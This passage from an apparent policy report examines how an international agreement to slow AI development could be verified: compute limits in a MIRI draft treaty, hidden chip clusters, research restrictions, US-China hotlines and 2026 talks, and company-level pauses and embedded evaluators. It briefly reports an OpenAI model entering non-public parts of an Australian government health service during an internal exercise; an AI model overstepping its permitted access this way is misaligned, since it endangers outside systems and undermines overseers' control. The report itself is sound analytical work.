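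| **Shared or on-site secure facility** | Designed | Everything a laboratory brings into it |
| **Limits on links between chips** | Designed | Very little |
| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | In use in other fields | Anything the staff know |

Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while new security features inside the chips would take years. Progress so far has been slower. *Fides*, an open-source software version of a network monitor, cites a report by Amodo Design, a company building prototypes for the AI Futures Project's plan for a verified slowdown. Amodo divided the work into 17 parts and rated only four as active, and most of the others had not started or were not on track. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their gateway to cost about a few months' pay for a small team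 of engineers, plus a modest sum for parts, so a shortage of money can't fully explain the slow progress.

The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI may automate AI research in 2027, well before anyone could finish this work at its present pace. Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching the chips off as a cruder fallback. Inspectors could use existing equipment to confirm that a building is drawing no power, which is far easier than finding out what its chips are computing. But the same chips serve customers, hospitals and armies, so governments would probably accept a shutdown only for some of their chips, or for a short time in an emergency.

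## Detecting secret projects and limiting research

Checking declared chips, or even switching them off, does nothing about chips that a state has hidden or research that needs few chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the full text of an agreement meant to cover both. In November 2025, they thought their draft would be technically sufficient if states adopted it soon, but accepted that the political will for it did not exist.

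### The MIRI draft

The United States and China would lead a coalition that any country could join. They would be the first two members of its Executive Council, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the system. Countries could keep using their existing AI models, but they would stop building more capable general ones until researchers knew how to do so safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues propose introducing the agreement in stages, starting with declarations and exchanges of information and adding binding limits later.

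The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. The main limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

| Activity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Training a new model** | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| **Training a new model** | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| **Further training of an existing model** | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
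| **Keeping AI chips together or networked** | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only at declared, monitored sites |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so their draft limits training compute instead. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute would be dangerous, and to leave room for better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the draft would ban training another model with that much compute. Existing models need a separate limit because developers have already published many of them, and no treaty can recall those.

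The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

Other proposals set very different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and only four specified the amount of compute above which training runs would be banned. Besides the MIRI draft, one set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP and two set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's limit.

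Scher and colleagues expect governments to find every cluster of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest within two years. But the treaty text gives states 120 days to register all of them, a deadline many would probably miss without meaning to cheat. Inspectors would then have trouble telling whether a government that missed it was slow or dishonest.

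### How much compute a state could hide

Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts, but smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

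These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each, if it could get the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. That would be larger than Huawei's site at Horinger. They estimate that about a million AI chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search of ownership records, which roughly limits how large a secret cluster could be. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s to China.

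A hidden site matters only if it can do something dangerous before anyone finds it. The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed and assumes all the chips work on a single training run.

| Hidden chips (H100 equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 117 days | 320 years |
| **1,000** | 12 days | 32 years |
| **5,000** | 2.3 days | 6.4 years |
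| **10,000** | 1.2 days | 3.2 years |
| **100,000** | 3 hours | 117 days |

A state with 5,000 hidden chips could break the MIRI limit over a weekend, but would need more than six years for a run a thousand times larger. With 2025 methods, a run just over the limit would only produce something like a 2025 model. Small hidden sites are therefore a serious danger mainly if algorithms improve greatly, or if the chips run automated researchers instead of training a large model.

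Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how long a site would stay hidden. Past violations of arms agreements are a rough guide, and outsiders often took years to find them. But a site with 100,000 chips could complete the largest run in the table in only four months.

The danger also grows while an agreement is in force, if states keep adding chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind, with compute doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. This is more than six months because the follower can copy less from the leader as the gap closes. After two years, the follower would have far more chips and need only 5.7 months.

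The leader then has less time to respond to cheating, so it needs closer and more expensive monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth its cost to both countries for about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, this would rise to nearly 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth starting. The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. Gan's numbers are illustrative and leave out the security risks of letting inspectors in, but a long pause does need a limit on new chips as well as on training. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council could cap each year's chip production.

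### Better algorithms

A limit in FLOP gets weaker as developers learn to do more with each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP would produce as capable a model in a little over four years as a run of 10²⁴ does now. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then train in a week a model that today would require a run the draft bans. This hundredfold reduction would take two years if the compute needed fell tenfold each year, or 11 years if a ban on research slowed the fall to a factor of 1.5 each year.

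Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two years of ordinary progress. The draft lets the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, so either the United States or China could block its extension.

Recent data from OpenAI suggest that progress may have sped up. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published a version of this measure for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, tested on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this measure fell by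 about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, some seven times as fast.

This does not mean that the compute needed for a given model is falling seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a company trains with more compute, and a limit on FLOP would stop that part of the improvement. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that the jump was largely a one-off, because OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and moved on to larger runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

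These explanations are compatible, since two years of delayed research would include better algorithms. Even a one-off jump would be a problem for a treaty. If it cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, a training run at the MIRI limit would match one that used three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's, eliminating the safety margin.

Governments could instead limit the loss itself, which would take better algorithms into account. Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's response to Pachocki, points out that loss is a poor guide to the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*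 (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. The MIRI draft's separate limit on further training is therefore sensible, and a limit on loss would need something similar. Inspectors would also have to test the model to measure its loss, while they can estimate FLOP from the chips and time used.

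Limits on training might themselves slow the search for better algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, a new method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A state that kept to the MIRI limit could not get the full benefit of such a method or easily discover how well it worked. How much this would help is uncertain. Davidson expects only a small effect on the process that paper examines, in which AI would rapidly improve itself without more chips.

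### Research that needs few chips

Limits on compute would not last by themselves, so the draft also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored sites, and better ways to design and manufacture AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Governments could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish banned research, but work on particular uses, such as finding new drugs, would remain legal.

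It would be hard to decide where ordinary work ended and banned research began. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model design by a factor of 3.7. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the balance may differ in large models, but a ban that covered only model design could miss most of the progress. The MIRI draft counts selecting and generating data as AI methods, but companies also collect and clean data for many harmless purposes.

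More encouragingly, few people have the relevant skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only a few hundred may be critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects, track where they were employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. If many leading researchers suddenly moved to an unnamed employer, that would be a useful warning of a secret project.

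Interviews would be less reliable. The draft lets a researcher's own government supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct by the foreign officials, but few people would reveal a secret state project in front of the government running it. Even willing organisations are hard to assess. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's findings about Anthropic remained uncertain after 11 weeks of study and interviews with about 15 employees.

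Whistleblowers could report what interviews missed. The draft would cancel secrecy agreements that stop them from reporting violations, forbid retaliation against them and their families, and offer them asylum abroad. States could also pay them, although Scher and colleagues worry that this would look like bribing citizens to betray their country. These protections would probably work better in the United States, where staff at AI companies already talk to reporters, than in China. A Chinese engineer would have to leave the country, probably with relatives, before asylum could help. The United States would therefore learn less from whistleblowers than China would.

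Watching people will also become less useful as AI does more of the research. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that once models could, governments would have to control their use as well as their training, and that this would be much harder to verify. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models are now at or near that point. A 2027 version of the draft would need rules on running existing models, which the original mostly leaves unregulated.

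### The cost to scientific freedom

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Scientists under no suspicion would have to answer questions from foreign officials and let the authorities track their careers. A lecturer could break the law by explaining a more efficient training method to a class.

The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen with no access to government files. Courts have not settled whether this is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Restrictions on AI would affect many more people. About 70,000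 attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical skills.

Some gentler measures have worked in other fields. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar, in California, agreed among themselves to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA. From 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, so they had less reason to sell their skills. Similar payments could help AI researchers who lost their jobs under an agreement, and might make them less hostile to it. Neither measure would stop a government that wanted to cheat.

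Critics may also fear that the agreement would give governments new ways to repress people. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would be worse, because it could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. That argument is strong if the agreement works. But a government could keep its new powers over scientists even if the agreement failed, and one that already monitors its citizens closely could easily abuse them.

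### Combining several weak channels

States can combine weak ways of finding a secret project, just as they can combine layers of monitoring for declared chips. Suppose whistleblowers, spies and records of chip sales each have a 40 per cent chance of exposing a project in any year. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. The chance that at least one exposes the project is therefore about 78 per cent within a year and 95 per cent within two.

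In practice the three channels would often fail together. A project with a small, loyal staff, a military site and smuggled chips would be hard for any of them to detect. Suppose half of all projects are careless and half are well hidden, and each channel has a 70 per cent yearly chance of exposing a careless project but only a 10 per cent chance of exposing a well-hidden one. Each channel still finds 40 per cent of projects in the first year, but together they do much worse than they would if they failed independently. The table also includes a case in which all three channels depend on the same clue and so are no better than one. All the table's figures assume that the chance of detection is spread evenly over time.

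| | Four months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Channels fail independently** | 40% | 78% | 95% |
| **Half of projects are well hidden** | 40% | 62% | 73% |
| **The project is well hidden** | 10% | 27% | 47% |
| **All channels depend on the same clue** | 16% | 40% | 64% |

A government that decided to cheat would try to hide its project well, so the third row is probably the best guide. In the RAND example, monitors needed a 58 per cent chance of detecting cheating in time if they were to deter it. In that row they would fall short even after two years, and for a four-month project they would fall short in every row. A fourth channel would help most if it could find projects that the others miss. If it had a 40 per cent yearly chance of exposing even a well-hidden project, the chance of detecting one within a year would rise from 27 to 56 per cent.

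Inspectors would then have to confirm the suspicion. Under the MIRI draft, a state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a demand from the Executive Council, up to 20 times a year. But the Council could make this demand only by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow such a veto. In MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a majority of a 15-member council could order an inspection.

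The veto may make the two governments more willing to sign, but it weakens the agreement in the case that matters most. If Beijing blocked an inspection, Washington would have to rely on its own intelligence and decide whether the refusal was evidence of guilt. The draft would then let Washington take "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks and air strikes on data centres.

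## Building confidence before a treaty

Two governments that distrust each other are unlikely to start with an agreement like MIRI's, under which one of them might eventually bomb the other's data centres. They could start with confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notifications, to lower suspicion. These measures can show that a government wants to avoid conflict, stop its rival from mistaking an accident for an attack, and get officials used to exchanging information. But they don't limit capabilities, so both states could adopt all of them and still race to superintelligence.

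A step reveals little about a government's intentions if a government that meant to cheat would take it too. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that the United States would keep an agreement. The table uses invented but plausible numbers to show how China's trust would change.

| Step | Chance that an honest government takes it | Chance that a cheating government takes it | China's trust if the US takes it | China's trust if the US refuses |
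|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting up a hotline** | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| **Promptly reporting its own serious AI accident** | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| **Letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories** | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

A hotline costs so little that agreeing to one proves almost nothing, though refusing one looks bad. Its main use is to prevent mistakes.

### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

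During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. Partly to save time, Khrushchev later used Radio Moscow to announce that he would withdraw the missiles. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals. It carried typed messages rather than speech and was working by the end of August.

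The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow why. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast. The hotline also carried at least one falsehood. In December 1979 Leonid Brezhnev told President Carter that Afghanistan's government had invited Soviet troops in, when those troops had just killed its leader.

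The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely and sometimes colliding, and their crews practised attacks on each other. Without having to give up any ships, the two navies agreed to keep a safe distance, signal their movements and stop aiming guns and missiles at each other's ships in mock attacks. They also agreed to meet every year to go over complaints.

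In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones found that serious incidents had become much less common since the agreement. Better relations in the early 1970s probably explain part of the decline, but the agreement kept working after relations soured, and the annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. It worked less well where the two countries disagreed about the law. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow said the Americans had no right to enter.

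Both measures depended on officials being willing to use them, and China's record is poor. After an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, Chinese officials left the American ambassador's calls unanswered for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have often treated such contacts as a favour they can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when a hotline matters most.

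### The agreement of September 2026

Trump hosted Xi in Washington in September 2026, and afterwards both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due "by" November according to the American announcement and "in" November according to the Chinese one.

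The American name for the dialogue is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the two governments have not agreed to discuss superintelligence in the strict sense. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese government continued to write "AI".

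Officials had already held a first session on AI during trade talks shortly before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Linking AI to trade gave it the attention of powerful officials, including US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but it also means that a quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks. The two countries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). China's announcement of the memorandum gave few details.

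Neither government has said what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel, or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

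OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether the accident was a US attack. Washington could have helped by sending a quick warning, but only if OpenAI had noticed the problem and reported it. An incident channel between governments therefore needs rules requiring companies to report to their own government first.

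The Chinese side seems to want fairly detailed rules. In *What Will China and the US Discuss in November's AI Dialogue?*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiators, who hoped to agree on what makes a risk "major", which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report one. Bessent wanted a channel for warnings too, and an exchange on how to test models, according to Ifeng's *Bessent: US to Consult China on "Super Intelligence" at APEC* (2026).

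A deadline would make the channel more informative. If each side had to report a serious accident within, for example, 24 hours, its rival could compare the reports with what its own intelligence services had found. Honest reports would build trust even though the accidents were alarming. A false report could do a lot of damage, as Brezhnev's message did. A government that had ordered a cyberattack might call it an accident, and analysts would need evidence from the affected network to tell the difference.

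### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", which covers far more than AI.

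Bessent announced something more specific the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that both leaders agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This would go further than Joe Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes only Xi's general remark about human control. If the leaders did make a military commitment, they have yet to publish a text that either could hold the other to. A foreign government would also find it hard to check whether a person had made a decision or just approved the software's recommendation.

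Neither government seems to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue. On 24 November a caption in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the session as due that month. The leaders may have treated their own meeting as the November exchange, or officials may have been late. A short delay is weak evidence of bad faith, but a second missed date would strengthen that evidence. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

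The governments have less time than their Cold War predecessors had. The hotline agreement came eight months after the Cuban crisis, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement took four years from the first American proposal in 1968. If AI automates AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, there may be time to get a simple channel working, but probably not to negotiate a detailed code of conduct from scratch. The governments could begin by naming officials who can be reached at any hour, sending test messages and rehearsing their response to an imaginary accident. Rehearsals would also show whether the officials answer, which a signed agreement cannot show.

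### Chip controls and opposition at home

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, which let them use Nvidia's chips without importing them. The new rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

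The two countries can read this rule very differently. Bessent said on American television that the US lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Beijing could see the rule as an attempt to win the race while talking about safety. Asia Times (2026) reported this suspicion in China well before the rule appeared. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and they expected it to tighten its controls anyway. The November rule will have made that view more persuasive.

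China can retaliate. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China had also suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which have many uses in electronics and weapons, but the suspension was due to expire later in November. The article quotes the economist Alicia García Herrero as saying that officials in Beijing blame the latest restrictions on divisions within Trump's administration. If they are right, the restrictions are weaker evidence of Trump's own intentions, but they give China another reason to doubt that he could keep a promise about AI, since he may be unable to restrain his own departments.

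Export controls also affect how easily the United States and China could verify an agreement later. Licence applications would show Washington which foreign data centres serve Chinese companies, and a shared registry of chips would need the same information. China gets no comparable information about American computing. The controls encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200s they may buy under licence, as they try to build a domestic supply. If they succeed, inspectors will no longer be able to count most of the world's AI chips at a handful of factories outside China.

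Washington could offer to ease the remote-access rule in return for Chinese openness, for example by licensing data centres that let both governments monitor large training runs. An American government would be unlikely to do this if it only wanted to get as far ahead as possible, so Beijing would learn more about American intentions from the offer than from another hotline. But easing the rule would also give China more computing power, and American critics would call it a concession to a rival.

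Even the talks have opponents in Washington. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, said that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump also rejected global rules that might constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). An incident channel is compatible with this position, but a shared limit on training would be much harder to reconcile with it. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that California could try cooperation first because the federal government might move slowly. That could produce useful rules for the many AI companies based there, but a state cannot make treaties or lift export controls.

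### Anthropic's delay

A company can slow down without waiting for either government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

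The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks. The effect might be so small because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but even if the true figure were ten times larger, the postponement would be about a month at most.

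The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to improve security and alignment, so that its next model is harder to steal and less likely to escape control. But those benefits mostly concern Anthropic's own model and do little to slow a race.

The six-week delay is a fairly weak signal to China. It is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders take the risks seriously, because they gave up some time in a very competitive market. It is much weaker evidence about the United States, whose government neither ordered the delay nor promised to extend it to other companies. Chinese officials may also remember that Amodei wants democracies to achieve military superiority through AI, and they could reasonably see the delay as careful preparation to win the race.

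Unilateral restraint by governments has had mixed results. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The Soviet Union had stopped nuclear tests in August 1985, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviets resumed in February 1987. Bush's offer suited both governments because Gorbachev was losing control of his country and both men worried about who might get hold of the weapons. A unilateral pause in AI is more likely to be reciprocated if the other side is also frightened, and if the first side says in advance what response would make it extend the pause.

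### Evaluators inside the companies

Chinese officials cannot see whether Anthropic is keeping its promise, but some outsiders probably can. In October 2026 the company gave six staff of METR, an independent evaluator, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can demand narrow redactions. If the company secretly began a large training run before January, they would have a good chance of noticing.

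OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements could help prepare for inspections between states. The companies will find out which rooms, records and staff an outsider needs to see, how to protect secrets, and how long a useful report takes. Until now, engineers and lawyers have mostly had to guess. China can also learn something about American progress from public reports. This could reassure Beijing, or alarm it if the reports show a laboratory automating its research quickly.

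But the evaluators differ from international inspectors in ways that matter to a rival. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, without the legal powers of a bank examiner. The companies chose organisations they already knew, whereas inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty worked for the other side. The companies can also hide information, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of the key evidence in METR's earlier study. Beijing would have little reason to rely on a report that an American company had edited, and Washington would be at least as wary of a Chinese evaluator at DeepSeek.

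Argentina and Brazil moved from friendly visits to inspections. In the 1980s each suspected the other of working towards a nuclear bomb, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1987 Argentina's president showed his Brazilian counterpart around a uranium enrichment plant that Argentina had built in secret, and Brazil returned the invitation the next year. In 1991 they set up a joint agency that still sends each country's inspectors to check the other's sites.

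The United States and China could copy the early stages of what Argentina and Brazil did. Each could station its own evaluators in its leading laboratories, agree with the other on a common report format, and later add experts from a country both trust. A joint visit to a single data centre would follow. The comparison is limited because Argentina and Brazil had both recently replaced military governments with elected ones, had no dispute as serious as the one over Taiwan, and had secrets worth much less than a frontier model. Still, a Chinese or American president who let the other side's experts walk through a leading laboratory would be giving some evidence of good faith, because a government intent on cheating would be very uncomfortable allowing it.

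### A cartel or resilience instead of a treaty

Some researchers doubt that a treaty limiting AI is achievable and look for something less ambitious. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" that would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI. They prefer a small group of leading states and companies to a universal treaty, because a few members with something to gain can agree on standards more easily. Governments could also help companies pay for compliance. Brundage's proposal for common safety standards and verification would need similar incentives, so the two ideas could work together.

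A cartel could support the pledge Bessent described. If armed forces marked their AI in an agreed way, outsiders would at least know which systems the rule about human involvement covered. They would also learn that a state using the markings was willing to make its military AI more visible, but they would learn little about whether one of its companies was building superintelligence.

Whether to include China is a harder problem. If China belonged to the cartel, the United States would have to share technical standards with the rival it is trying to outpace. If China did not belong, the cartel would look like another attempt to hold it back. When a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains in November, Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, objected to "closed and exclusive small circles". A Western cartel might make its members' AI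 safer, but it would probably add to the distrust that drives the race.

RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy does not require China's agreement. Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI sector better able to survive attacks and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to avoid a disaster whatever happens and to keep its options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

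Resilience could make restraint easier by making second place less frightening. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, suppose coming first is worth 100, the shared loss from racing is 100 and a careful country has a 20 per cent chance of beating one that races. If coming second is worth −100, a country needs to be 60 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If better defences raise the value of coming second to −20, it needs to be only 36 per cent sure. The United States could then accept weaker verification, and so could China if it took similar steps.

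Beijing would judge Rideout by the measures it could see. Backup power, spare data centres and better network security would mostly suggest fear of an attack. New weapons against Chinese AI systems could suggest preparation for one, even if Washington described them as purely defensive. Frelinger and Mueller's plan would therefore work better alongside a hotline and some explanation of what each programme is for. It also relies on the United States keeping up with a rival's AI. That is plausible if AI improves gradually, but defences built for last year's systems might fail against a superintelligence, whether a rival controlled it or nobody did.
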